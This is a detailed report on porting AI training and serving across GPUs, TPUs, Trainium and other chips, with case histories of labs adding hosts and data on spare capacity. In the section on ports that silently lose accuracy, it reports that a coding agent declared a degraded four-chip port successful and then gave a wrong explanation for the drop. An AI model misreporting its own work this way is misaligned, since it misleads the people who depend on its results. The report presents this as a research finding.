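Programmers write a kernel to fit the memory and arithmetic units of one kind of chip, so it often runs badly or not at all on another. The most important example is attention, the calculation in which a model relates each token to the others. Ringlein, Parnell and Stoica (2025), in *GPU Performance Portability Needs Autotuning*, compared several attention kernels on an Nvidia A100 and an AMD MI250. A plain 29-line PyTorch version ran on both, but 6 to 13 times slower than the hand-tuned libraries. The Nvidia library has about 69,000 lines, and programmers had to change more than 40 percent of the code to make it fast on the AMD chip. Even between Nvidia chips, adapting the same library to the next generation, Hopper, took over a year.

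Ringlein and colleagues replaced the hand tuning with an automatic search. They wrote one attention kernel in Triton, a language that works on both makers' GPUs, and left some settings open, such as how much data each step handles. Software then compiled the kernel with many combinations of settings, timed each one and kept the fastest. The search took up to 24 hours on each chip. The kernel was about 1,100 lines long and ran at 78 to 230 percent of the speed of the hand-tuned libraries.

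The kernel's speed depended on searching for the best settings on each GPU. When the team reused the best settings from one GPU on the other, the kernel lost at least 20 percent of its speed, and in the worst case 93 percent. Some settings did not work at all. A lab that had written its kernels for automatic tuning could therefore move this layer of its software between Nvidia and AMD in days. But of the 57 Triton kernels that the team counted in vLLM, a popular program for serving models, only seven used automatic tuning.

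Triton helps less on chips that work differently from GPUs. Meta's MTIA-2i, a chip for running trained models, sends commands to specialized units, and its programs have to manage the on-chip memory themselves. Meta had to write a new compiler before the chip could run any Triton kernels, according to *Triton for MTIA* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2026). The paper has 43 authors, which suggests the work took considerable effort.

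With the compiler in place, Meta moved 16 kernels from GPUs to the new chip. Eleven worked without changes and were fast enough to use. Of the other five, two needed small changes to how they calculated memory addresses, and one needed an explicit conversion between number formats. Zhu and colleagues rewrote the most complex kernels to use the new chip's strengths. This is a good result for a chip so unlike a GPU, but 16 kernels is a small sample, and "fast enough" meant fast enough to unblock a product.

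Google and Amazon have written compilers for TPUs and Trainium, so a lab moving to those chips would not have to write its own. It would still have to replace its CUDA or Triton kernels with ones in Pallas or NKI and tune them. Until then, it could often use code generated by the compiler, which would be slower but would let the rest of the port go ahead.

### Dividing the model among chips

Engineers can divide a model by splitting each layer's arithmetic among several chips or by putting different layers on different chips. They can also run copies of the model on different data, and large training runs combine these methods. The best combination depends on each chip's memory and the speed of the links between chips, so engineers have to choose again on new hardware. In JAX, they mark how to divide each array and XLA generates the communication between chips, so changing the division can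 take only a few lines of code. Code that calls Nvidia's communication library directly takes more work to adapt.

The model's structure limits how many chips can share a layer. Some layers of Gemma 4 31B have only four key-value heads, so the engineers could not split those heads evenly over more than four chips. Yu (2026), in *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, ran into a similar limit when serving a 540-gigabyte version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 16 Huawei Ascend chips. Each layer could spread over at most eight chips. Eight 64-gigabyte chips hold only 512 gigabytes, so Yu divided the layers between two groups of eight.

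That division relied on code that the standard setup had never run. The software merged several streams of intermediate results at the border between the two groups when it should have kept them separate. The model still produced output, but it was corrupted. Yu applied 12 patches to Huawei's version of vLLM and switched off several speed optimizations that caused errors with this model. Chip faults still occasionally stopped the service under heavy load. After the patches, the model matched or exceeded its reference scores in a test that made it answer directly.

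An American lab is unlikely to move to Huawei chips, and Yu worked with software that was still new and an unusual model. Yu's case is therefore closer to the difficult end of the range a lab might face than to the middle.

### Ports that run and still give wrong results

Even a correct port gives slightly different results because of rounding. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI, the next numbers after 256 are 258 and 260, so 257 rounds back to 256. A chip that adds 1 to 256 and then adds another 1 still gets 256, while a chip that adds the two ones first gets 258. Chips usually keep running totals in a more precise format, which makes such errors much smaller, but two chips will still rarely agree to the last digit.

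The formats also differ. In the Gemma experiment, the TPU serving software stored the model's working memory in 8-bit numbers by default, while the GPU software used 16 bits. The 8-bit format doubled the number of long requests the TPU could hold at once, but it meant the two systems did not do identical arithmetic. If a lab has compressed its weights into a format the new chip cannot multiply, it has to convert them and test the model again.

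Wen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, built 100,000 test models by recombining parts of about 4,000 real ones, and ran them with the same random inputs on five chips to measure disagreement between the chips' results. They treated two results as equal if the difference was no more than 0.0005 plus 0.01 percent of the value. The table compares each chip with an Nvidia H200.

| Chip | Results that agree with Nvidia | Operations with hardware support |
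|---|---|---|
| AMD MI300X | 99.8% | 488, the same as Nvidia |
| Intel Max 1100 | 99.6% | 449 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 94.9% | 407 |
| Apple M4 Pro | 85.9% | 332 |

The AMD figure is reassuring for a lab that might move between Nvidia and AMD GPUs. But the study did not include TPUs or Trainium, and each model ran on a single chip. Random combinations with random inputs trigger unusual cases more often than a real model would, so the rates are a better guide to which chips have mature software than to how often a port will fail.

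Some of the disagreements came from faulty operations. Wen and colleagues found 13 on the Huawei chip, most of them used in training. Others came from how the chips handled values that are not ordinary numbers, such as the result of an overflow. Engineers rely on these values spreading through the calculation as a warning, but one AMD operation appeared to replace them with estimates from neighboring data, and a common operation on the Apple chip turned them into zeros. Compilers also introduced faults. About 2 percent of the models failed to compile on the Huawei and Apple chips, compared with fewer than 0.1 percent on Nvidia and AMD chips. On the Huawei and Apple chips, about 1.1 percent of the models gave different results after compilation.

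Programs can also depend on behavior that the language does not guarantee. Several of the kernels that Meta moved read blocks of data that extended past the end of an array, without specifying what to put in the empty places. Some GPUs filled those places with zeros, so the fault did no harm there. Meta's chip left whatever was in memory, which caused wrong numbers and sometimes made the kernel access invalid addresses.

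A port can lose accuracy even when every setting in the program is right. In work by Sun and colleagues, an agent ported a fine-tuning program to a single TPU chip, where it reached 86.54 percent accuracy, against 86.53 on the GPU. On four chips, the program finished without an error or warning and the agent reported success, but accuracy was only 84.89 percent. The probable cause was the way the program clipped the gradient, which is the change that the training data suggests for the weights. Clipping limits the size of that change. The GPU program clipped the gradient for all 32 examples in a batch at once. On the TPUs, an unchanged library made each chip clip the gradient of its own eight examples before the chips averaged the results.

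The order of averaging and clipping can change the direction in which the weights move. In an invented example, four chips calculate gradients of 4, −1, −1 and −1, and the clipping limit is 1. The original program averages first and gets 0.25, which is under the limit, so it uses 0.25. If each chip clips first, the gradients become 1, −1, −1 and −1, and their average is −0.5, so the weights move in the opposite direction.

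When the researchers asked for an explanation, the agent wrongly attributed the loss to the TPU's lower-precision multiplication, but the single-chip run had used the same precision and matched the GPU's results. Finding the fault required comparing the run with results from the old chip.

### Coding agents as porting labor

In their main experiment, Sun and colleagues drew ten PyTorch research projects from a pool of 148. They had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 5.5, try to move one experiment from each project to a TPU v5e chip with 16 gigabytes of memory.

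| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Projects that met their goal on the TPU | 8 of 10 |
| Projects that were also faster and cheaper than on the GPU | 3 of 10 |
| Median agent time per project | 1.88 hours |
| Median cost of the agent per project | $9.74 (range $2.00 to $22.55) |
| Median number of attempts per project | 6.5 |
| Failed attempts | 53 of 70 |
| Failed attempts with no error message | 26 |
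| Average human interventions per project | 2.4 |

In three of the eight successes, the original code had failed to reproduce its paper's claim even on the GPU, and the researchers accepted the port because it matched the GPU run. One of the two failed projects never finished a run, and the other produced a model that was clearly worse than on the GPU. The agent time excludes time spent waiting for a person or a machine, and the cost excludes the chips used for failed attempts and checks.

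The agent worked cheaply and fast but was weak at checking results. It stopped runs that were far too slow, but it never stopped one on its own because the results had drifted. The researchers had also set up automatic comparisons between short GPU and TPU runs, which stopped seven ports for differences in loss or accuracy. Six of those were false alarms, caused for instance by random variation in generated text. A person had to decide each time whether the difference mattered, and only seven of the 148 projects came with their own tests to help with this.

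*A Multi-agent AI System for Deep Learning Model Migration* (Nikolov, Konrad and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Google has used in its own business to convert models from TensorFlow, an older Google framework, to JAX. One agent plans the work, others write the code with the help of AI-generated examples, and AI judges assess code that has no tests. Nikolov, Konrad and colleagues report that migrations took between an eighth and a sixth of the usual time. This is better evidence about commercial software than ten research projects, but the system changes the framework rather than the chip, and Google assessed its own tool.

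Writing fast kernels is probably harder for agents than converting framework code. Most tests of this skill use GPU languages and problem sizes, so a good score on them does not show that an agent can write for TPUs. *JAXBench* (2026), by Tschand, Hong and colleagues, provides 50 JAX workloads for testing agents on the TPU v6e. For some workloads, it includes Pallas kernels written by experts to compare with an agent's. Its problems are large enough to keep the chip's matrix unit busy, because on smaller ones a kernel's design hardly affects its speed.

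Faster coding shortens only part of a port. Suppose a port would take people 90 days, with 60 spent writing code and 30 on test runs on the new chips. If agents wrote the code in a sixth to an eighth of the time, the port would still take about 38 to 40 days, most of it for test runs. Agents can also shorten testing by finding the causes of faults sooner, but they don't shorten the wait for a fault that appears only after a week of training.

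A lab would need some computing capacity to run the agents, but the bills in the experiment suggest that a small part of its remaining capacity would be enough. A lab that had lost every host could still rent another company's agent, if that company was willing to take it as a customer.

### AXLearn, a system designed for several chips

After years of preparation, Apple can train models on GPUs, TPUs and Trainium2 from one codebase, according to *AXLearn* (Lee, Lan and colleagues, 2025). Apple built the software, also called AXLearn, so it could use whichever chips were available and cheap. A small team began in late 2021 with PyTorch, then rebuilt the system on JAX and XLA. By 2025, hundreds of developers were using it, with more than 10,000 experiments under development at a time.

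AXLearn separates the description of the model from the choices that depend on the chip. A short set of rules, about ten lines in one example, states how to divide the model and save memory on a given kind of chip, and AXLearn applies them when a job starts. The XLA compiler handles the rest. Lee and colleagues found that the compiler alone did not give the best performance, so AXLearn also uses a different attention kernel on each kind of chip. Specialists must write these kernels and update them as the hardware changes.

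The table shows how well the same code used each chip when training two of Meta's Llama 2 models. The third column gives the share of the chips' theoretical peak speed that went into useful arithmetic. The last column divides the published total by the number of chips.

| Model | Chips | Share of peak speed | Tokens per second per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 256 H100 GPUs | 54% | 11,700 |
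| | 256 TPU v5p | 66% | 6,600 |
| | 1,024 Trainium2 | 24% | 3,400 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion weights | 512 H100 GPUs | 40% | 890 |
| | 512 TPU v5p | 68% | 700 |
| | 1,024 Trainium2 | 25% | 370 |

AXLearn worked on all three chips, but a lab could not swap them one for one. For the larger model, it would need about 2.4 Trainium2 chips to replace each H100. This is partly because Trainium2 is a slower chip and partly because the software leaves three quarters of its speed unused, which more tuning might improve. On GPUs, supporting several chips did not always make AXLearn slower than Megatron-LM, Nvidia's own training software. Megatron-LM was faster on the larger model, at 47 percent of peak, but not on the smaller one, where it reached 45 percent.

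A lab waiting for new chips can use AXLearn to compile a training job on an ordinary computer and check whether it will fit in the new chips' memory. Engineers can therefore find many errors before the chips arrive, but they still need the real chips to measure speed and find the silent faults.

### From a few chips to a frontier run

The controlled ports used between one and 16 chips, while a frontier training run may use 100,000. The best evidence for scales in between comes from Apple. When it expanded a job with a 150-billion-weight model from 8,192 to 32,768 TPU chips, the speed achieved fell only from 40.6 to 37.6 percent of the chips' peak. Its published tests on other hardware went up to only 512 GPUs and 1,024 Trainium2 chips, so they do not show whether the same code would scale as well on those chips.

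Hardware failures matter much more in a large port than in a small one. If a chip or the equipment around it fails once every five years on average, a job on four chips would stop about once in 15 months, and a job on 100,000 chips about every 26 minutes. In one failure that Apple measured on 32,768 TPUs, the job lost 21 minutes, even though AXLearn had spare chips ready and detected the fault immediately. At 100,000 chips, losing 21 minutes to each failure would waste most of the cluster's time. A lab that moves to a new kind of chip at that scale needs fast recovery software as well as correct arithmetic, and none of the small ports tested such software.

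Apple also ran into failures that it could not diagnose alone, including silently corrupted data and faults in the links between chips. It had to work closely with Google, Amazon and Nvidia to solve many of them. A lab that has fallen out with its old host would need this help from the new one. The new host would probably provide it, since it would have good reason to send engineers to a large new customer.

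The models in these experiments also differ from a lab's own. Someone had already written a JAX version of Gemma before Kishnani and colleagues began. Nobody outside a frontier lab could have done this for its unreleased model, which may also use operations that no public library supports. But the lab's engineers know their model far better than an agent that sees a research project for the first time, and they probably have better tests and more people.

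Because of these differences, any estimate for a frontier lab relies on judgment. A lab with no TPU or Trainium code could plausibly serve an existing model correctly on the new chips within a few weeks, though at reduced speed. Training efficiently on tens of thousands of them would more likely take several months, most of it spent on kernels, scaling and finding silent faults. A lab such as Anthropic, which already runs its models on several kinds of chip, could skip most of this work for any model it had ported before the cutoff.

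## Labs that have changed or added chips and hosts

Frontier labs have changed or added chips and hosts several times since 2021, and the dates of those moves are a rough check on the estimate of weeks for serving and months for training. Anthropic trained its early models on TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, then added Trainium, AMD's GPUs and a new host, SpaceX. OpenAI went from one host to at least six. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, tried to replace Nvidia's chips with Huawei's but, according to press accounts, could not train on Huawei's. Companies announce such deals promptly but seldom publish when the first job ran, so many of the intervals are approximate.

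### Anthropic's path to Trainium and AMD

Anthropic first tried Amazon's chips soon after its founding in 2021, according to Semafor. Annapurna Labs, the Amazon subsidiary that designs Trainium, gave Anthropic's researchers a first-generation chip to try over a weekend. Before the weekend was over, one of them had found a compiler flaw that was slowing the chip down. Gadi Hutt, a director at Annapurna, told Semafor that this convinced his team to keep working with Anthropic, but that the business side "took some time".

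In September 2023, Amazon announced that it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, which agreed to train and run future models on Amazon's chips. In December 2024, the two companies offered customers a faster version of a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, on Amazon's second-generation Trainium2 chips. Amazon opened the Project Rainier cluster in October 2025. Anthropic therefore had a public product on Trainium2 about 15 months after the agreement, and a cluster of frontier size after about 25 months.

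Most of that time was probably spent waiting for chips and buildings. Amazon did not put Trainium2 on general sale until December 2024, and it was still finishing well over a gigawatt of data centers for Anthropic during 2025, according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks such sites by satellite. The port itself must have taken less than 25 months, but the dates do not show how much less.

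Tom Brown, Anthropic's co-founder and chief compute officer, told Semafor that Anthropic was the only lab designing for more than one chip "because it's a huge cost to do that". He added that a lab reaps the benefits once it has paid that cost. Part of the cost is learning how a chip works beneath its official software. Nvidia tries to obscure its GPUs' instruction set, the basic commands that the hardware carries out, and Anthropic had hired engineers who could work it out. Amazon agreed to open Trainium's instruction set to Anthropic, which Brown called a key benefit of the switch. A lab that had just lost its host would want the same access from a new chipmaker, but it would have to negotiate while short of computing power.

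Anthropic had agreed to train its next Claude model at Rainier but at first used the site mostly for serving. This may be because serving is easier to move, but it may equally be because of demand, since Claude's users were already complaining about usage limits. The size of the site is also uncertain. Albergotti wrote that Claude was running on a million Trainium2 chips across Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi. Amazon announced the same day that Rainier had nearly 500,000 chips, and gave a million across its cloud only as a target for the end of the year.

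Anthropic agreed on July 22, 2026 to buy up to 2 gigawatts of AMD's MI450 GPUs, and the companies plan to start installing them in the first half of 2027, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026). That is about 5 to 11 months after the agreement. In the meantime, AMD will use Claude to speed up work on ROCm, the software that prepares models to run on its GPUs.

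Anthropic's prospectus lists AMD among the four chip families the lab uses, so Anthropic presumably already runs some AMD hardware. Downing notes that Anthropic does not disclose how its computing is divided among the four, so outsiders can't tell how much of it runs on AMD chips.

### The faults of August 2025

By the summer of 2025, Anthropic was serving Claude on TPUs, Nvidia GPUs and Trainium, and aimed for the same answer quality on all of them. In early August, users began to complain that the answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the decline to three overlapping faults.

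| Fault | Where it occurred | Began | Main fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | Anthropic's own service and, at much lower rates, those of Amazon and Google | August 5 | September 4 to 18 |
| Stray characters appeared in answers, such as Thai words in English text | TPU servers of Anthropic's own service | August 25 | September 2 |
| The model sometimes could not choose the most probable next token | TPU servers of Anthropic's own service | August 25 or 26 | September 4 and 12 |

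The first fault sent requests to the wrong servers and was unrelated to porting. It affected 0.8 percent of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model until August 29, when a routine load-balancing change made it much more common. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16 percent of requests. The other two faults occurred only on TPUs.

The third bug dated back to December 2024, when Anthropic's engineers noticed that Claude occasionally dropped the most probable token when it ran on TPUs. Two parts of the calculation that should have agreed were rounding numbers differently. The engineers added a workaround, then corrected the rounding and removed the workaround in August 2025. Removing it exposed another flaw, in a shortcut that Google's compiler offered for finding the most probable tokens quickly. The shortcut gave wrong results only for certain batch sizes and model configurations,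 and the error came and went depending on whether debugging tools were on.

Anthropic had trained earlier versions of Claude on TPUs, but its tests still missed all three faults. Claude often recovers from a single wrong token, so its benchmark scores barely changed. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited which conversations the engineers could read. The symptoms differed between platforms, which made the complaints look like random variation. Anthropic took a month to deploy a first fix for the routing fault and about ten days to start removing the third.

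The outside engineers in InfoQ's (2025) report saw the episode as a sign of how hard it is to run one service on three kinds of hardware. The evidence supports this for two of the three faults. Both were mild enough to tolerate in an emergency. A lab that had just lost its main host would accept a model that occasionally put a Thai word into an English answer.

Anthropic ended the two TPU faults by going back to its earlier software, then worked with Google's compiler engineers on the underlying flaw. A lab forced onto a new chip has no earlier version to go back to, and it can't expect the chipmaker's help if the chipmaker is also the host that cut it off.

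### Colossus 1: a ready cluster of familiar chips

Anthropic took over Colossus 1 much faster than it had adopted Trainium. It needed the capacity because its business was growing much faster than planned. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the conference where Anthropic announced the deal that the company had planned for about tenfold growth in 2026 but was on course for eightyfold. The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure* (2026) adds that users had complained for months of outages and usage limits.

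The talks may have been short. When the companies announced the deal on May 6, Elon Musk wrote that he had spent a lot of time with Anthropic's senior staff the week before. Anthropic expected to have all of the cluster's GPUs within a month, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic taps SpaceX's Colossus-1 data center for 220,000 GPUs to power Claude*. It raised the number of tokens developers could send to its Opus models each minute from 30,000 to 500,000 on the lowest tier, and from 2 million to 10 million on the highest.

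On May 20, Brown wrote that Anthropic would also spend June adding GB200s, a newer Nvidia chip, at Colossus 2, SpaceX's second cluster. By then Anthropic had doubled the limits for its coding tool, according to HotHardware. That suggests Claude was running in Memphis about two weeks after the announcement, although Anthropic could have raised the limits in expectation of the new chips. The reduced fees in May and June suggest the first block took one to two months to reach full use.

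No other documented move of this size was as quick. The cluster was already running, and Anthropic already had software for Nvidia GPUs.

Anthropic said it would use the new capacity mainly to relieve the limits on its products, which means serving. SpaceX had reportedly struggled to train its own model, Grok, at the site. Colossus 1 contains about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s, according to a report by the Korean investment bank Mirae Asset Securities cited in Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*. Because the chips in a large training run work in step, the fast ones wait for the slow ones. For serving, a lab can avoid this by putting each copy of the model on chips of one kind. Mirae said 11 percent of the cluster's theoretical speed went into useful work, compared with 40 percent or more at Meta and Google.

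The mixture of chips can explain only a small part of a figure as low as 11 percent. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100, and a GB200 roughly two and a half times as fast, so the cluster's full speed equals that of about 250,000 H100s. If every chip slowed to the pace of an H100, the cluster would still do the work of 220,000 H100s, a loss of 12 percent. That would take a well-run cluster from 40 percent to about 35 percent.

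The network more likely explains much of the rest. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into delays when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to two other campuses more than ten miles away, and that the site's own network equipment was aging. Long delays between campuses rule out a training run that spans them, but not one that stays within Memphis. Anthropic may therefore be able to train on part of the cluster, for instance the H100s alone. It could also serve its models from Memphis and use the chips this frees at Amazon or Google for training.

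Accounts of why SpaceX had such a cluster to rent differ in emphasis. Constantin writes that SpaceX could not make the site work for Grok, and denies that it simply had spare capacity. The Decoder infers that Grok alone could not earn enough to pay for the facility, and notes that SpaceX was about to go public and would benefit from a large paying customer. Both may be right. SpaceX had moved its training to Colossus 2, which uses only Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, so Colossus 1 was worth more to it rented out.

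A lab could not plan on finding a cluster like Colossus 1. It became available because one company had built more than it could use well and then moved on, just when Anthropic was looking. If Anthropic had needed to replace Amazon or Google that May, Colossus 1 would have covered only a small part of the lost capacity.

### An unstable H100 cluster at Google

A new host can fail to deliver a working cluster even when the lab knows the chip well. In 2023, Google Cloud gave Anthropic a cluster of Nvidia H100s that was slow and unstable, according to internal documents described in TheWrap's *Google’s AI Business Finds Itself at a Crossroads*. In mid-September, a senior Google engineer told more than 50 colleagues about the problem, and Google's managers ordered them to work on it seven days a week for the next month.

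Google had both the experience and the incentive to succeed. It had run large data centers for two decades, owned about 10 percent of Anthropic and regarded it as a key customer. The senior engineer wrote that the downside of not making it work was "too large". But the H100 was new then, and hosts have since had three years of practice with Nvidia's clusters, so a failure that serious is less likely today with a chip that has been on the market for a while. The risk is higher with a newly released chip, which may be the only kind hosts can still supply in quantity.

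Amazon announced its investment in Anthropic a week after the repair work began, though a person familiar with the deal said the two events were unrelated. Anthropic kept both companies as hosts. A lab with two hosts can keep working at one while the other repairs a cluster. After a cutoff, the replacement might be the lab's only host, and a month of repairs would add to the time spent finding the chips.

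### OpenAI's new hosts

OpenAI bought its computing through Microsoft alone until June 2024, when Microsoft and Oracle announced that Oracle would supply some of it. In January 2025, Microsoft gave up its exclusive hosting rights in exchange for the right to match other hosts' offers, and OpenAI then added hosts quickly. The dates in the table come from company announcements, except for the Google deal, which press reports revealed.

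| New host | Deal made public | First use | Full delivery | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | June 2024 | June or July 2025, at Abilene in Texas | Planned for mid-2026 at Abilene | Nvidia |
| CoreWeave | March 2025 | Unclear | Unclear; the contract runs to October 2030 | Nvidia |
| Google | June 2025 | By mid-July 2025 | Unclear | Probably Nvidia, with TPUs in tests |
| Amazon | November 2025 | The same month | Planned for the end of 2026 | Nvidia |
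| Cerebras | January 2026 | February 2026 | In stages through 2028 | Cerebras's own |

OpenAI started within weeks when the host already had working chips. Amazon and OpenAI said that OpenAI would begin using Amazon's existing data centers immediately, but they allowed about 13 months to supply the rest of a $38 billion order. Oracle had to wait for a new site at Abilene, where it received the first racks in June 2025, a year after the original announcement. OpenAI said in July that it had begun early training and serving there, though it may have used other Oracle capacity before that.

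Cerebras is the most surprising entry because its processor differs so much from a GPU. The company makes each one from a whole disc of silicon, which chipmakers normally cut into dozens of separate chips. OpenAI announced its agreement with Cerebras on January 14, 2026, and on February 12 released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a small and very fast coding model that runs on Cerebras's hardware. The engineers had almost certainly started the port before the announcement, because four weeks is too short for all of it. Cerebras had already served a model whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025, so its engineers knew how OpenAI built its models. The work was also limited to serving one small model.

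OpenAI has been much slower to adopt Google's TPUs in quantity. In mid-2025, after press reports that it had begun to rent them, OpenAI said it was only running early tests and had no plans to use them on a large scale. Well over a year later, a person quoted by Bloomberg said OpenAI intended to buy chips from Google, but Mint reports that the two companies had yet to settle the terms. OpenAI could get Nvidia chips from five hosts in the meantime and had little need for another kind, so technical difficulty may not be the reason for the delay. It had also announced that it would start using chips of its own design in late 2026.

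Microsoft kept OpenAI's existing systems running throughout, so none of the new hosts had to take over Microsoft's work. OpenAI could give each new host the jobs that suited it and leave the rest where they were.

### DeepSeek and Huawei's chips

DeepSeek came closer than Anthropic or OpenAI to being forced to change chips. American export rules limit which Nvidia chips Chinese companies can buy, and the Chinese government wants the country's labs to use domestic ones. In August 2025, the Financial Times, citing people with knowledge of the matter, reported that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips after the success of its R1 model that January.

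DeepSeek tried to train R1's successor on Huawei's Ascend chips but never completed a successful run, even after Huawei sent a team of engineers to DeepSeek's offices. The newspaper's sources blamed unstable hardware, slow links between the chips and weaker software than Nvidia's. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for serving. The newspaper reported that the training trouble was the main reason DeepSeek missed its planned May release.

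DeepSeek has since moved further toward serving its models on Huawei's chips. When it released its V4 models in April 2026, Huawei announced that its Ascend systems supported them. Yu's experiment, described earlier, showed that the smaller of these models runs correctly on Ascend chips once an engineer has patched the software. Evidence about training is thinner. In February 2026, Reuters reported a senior American official's claim that DeepSeek had trained its coming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which it was not allowed to buy. The claim comes from one person, and American officials have an interest in showing that Chinese labs depend on smuggled chips. If the claim is right, DeepSeek still trained its main model on Nvidia hardware more than a year after it came under pressure to stop.

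A lab in the United States would have better alternatives. Google has trained its own frontier models on TPUs for years, and Anthropic has done training runs on Trainium, so neither chip has the basic problems that DeepSeek's engineers met. Still, DeepSeek's failure suggests that estimates based on small ports may be too optimistic. DeepSeek has some of the best systems engineers in the field and had the chipmaker's staff on site, but after several months it had a working service on the new chips and had not managed to train a model on them.

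### Planned additions and forced moves

Except for DeepSeek's, these moves were all additions that a lab chose to make while its old hosts kept working. The lab could choose when to start, move the easiest jobs first, and compare each result with the old system. It also lost nothing if the new cluster came late. A lab forced to move after a cutoff would have none of these advantages, so it would probably need at least as long as Anthropic and OpenAI took to receive large amounts of capacity. Those times ranged from one or two months for a cluster that already existed to about a year for one that the host still had to build or fill.

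The same reasoning applies less well to software. Anthropic did not urgently need Trainium in 2022, and OpenAI did not urgently need TPUs in 2025, so neither put its whole staff on the job. After a cutoff, a lab would assign its best engineers to the port and drop most other projects. It would also have the coding agents of late 2026, which Anthropic lacked when it began working with Trainium. The years between Anthropic's weekend test and Rainier are therefore a poor guide to how fast it could port a model in an emergency. Only DeepSeek made its attempt under real pressure, and extra engineers did not help because the hardware itself was unreliable.

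Anthropic gives investors a more optimistic account in its prospectus, describing the computing that its orchestration software manages as "a single, fungible pool from multiple strategic partners". If all of that computing were interchangeable, Anthropic could lose any one host and continue all its work at a smaller scale.

Analysts quoted by Mint accept part of this. Patrick Moorhead, head of the research firm Moor Insights & Strategy, thinks a customer that can shift work across four kinds of chip can negotiate from a much stronger position. Ashish Nadkarni of IDC says such a customer is also less exposed to swings in Nvidia's supply. But Moorhead adds that moving between chips remains difficult, especially for training, and that Anthropic is now presenting an old mix of chips to investors as a core advantage.

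Anthropic's history fits Moorhead's view better than it fits the word "fungible". In both of its largest documented additions, Rainier and Colossus 1, Anthropic at first used the new chips mostly for serving. It did put more than 220,000 GPUs to use within about two months, which few other labs could have done, but those were Nvidia chips, which its software already supported. The fault report shows that even serving did not work quite the same way on every chip in 2025. Anthropic may well have improved since then, as it has had another year to work on the problem and trains at least some models on Trainium.

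The difference matters most when the cutoff interrupts a large training run. Suppose a lab has 100 units of computing (the numbers are invented). Its main training run uses 30 units, all at one host, while serving uses 30 and experiments use 40, at other hosts and on other chips. The lab then loses the first host. If its software can train on any of its chips, it stops 30 units of experiments and resumes the run from the last checkpoint within days. If its training software works only on the lost host's kind of chip, serving and experiments continue, but the run stops until engineers port the software or the lab finds 30 units of the old chip elsewhere. The lab loses 30 percent of its computing in either case, but in the second its next model may also be delayed by months.

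## Market data on how much capacity is free

After a cutoff, a lab can replace its chips quickly only if some host has spare capacity, meaning accelerators that are installed, powered and free to rent now or at short notice. Nobody publishes a count of these. The best evidence is data on who owns and uses the world's chips, and indirect signs such as rents and waiting times. In 2026 most of those signs pointed to a shortage. A lab that lost a gigawatt of computing capacity late in the year could probably find only a small part of it free at once. It would have to get the rest from other customers or new deliveries, which would take at least several months.

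### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a public database, measures computing capacity in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. It divides a chip's peak speed by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million of them were running if hosts need three months to install a chip, or 12 million if they need six. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the total, by Epoch AI's count. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google alone held about a quarter, and that three quarters of its share was TPUs.

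The table shows how much computing five leading developers used in December 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The last column divides the median by 16 million.

| Developer | Median estimate, H100-equivalents | 90 percent range | Share of running chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
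| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceX's AI division | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

These five used about 38 percent of the running chips, and others were using the remaining 62 percent. Google and Meta use their own large AI models to choose advertisements and videos, and smaller developers train and serve language, image and biology models. Some of the chips are in China, where an American lab could hardly use them. A lab that wanted some of this 62 percent would usually have to displace an existing user.

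### What the hosts have already sold

A host's backlog is the revenue it expects from contracts that customers have already signed. The Tribune's *Microsoft revenue rises 19% to USD 92.3 billion as cloud growth accelerates* (2026) reports that Microsoft's backlog was $677 billion at the end of September 2026, and that its finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply. Thubron's *Meta has been secretly relying on Google's AI* reports that Google Cloud's backlog nearly doubled in the first quarter to more than $460 billion. CoreWeave's backlog rose from $104.2 billion in June to $132.5 billion at the end of September.

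Backlogs are a poor measure of spare capacity because they mostly cover future service. CoreWeave (2026) had more than 1.7 gigawatts running at the end of September and contracts for over 4.6 gigawatts of power, so nearly two thirds of the contracted power was not yet in use. At its third-quarter revenue of $3.7 billion, the company would need nine years to work through its backlog, so customers have evidently contracted for chips that it has not yet installed. Microsoft's backlog also includes office software.

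A backlog can stop growing because demand is weakening or because the host has little capacity left to sell. Microsoft's backlog was flat over the quarter, and new commercial bookings fell 12 percent from a year earlier. Freedom Bunker's *MSFT Rises On Azure Beat… But Bookings Shrink And Backlog Stalls* (2026) treats this as a warning about future demand. But revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud, grew 48 percent in the same quarter, so a shortage of capacity could also explain it.

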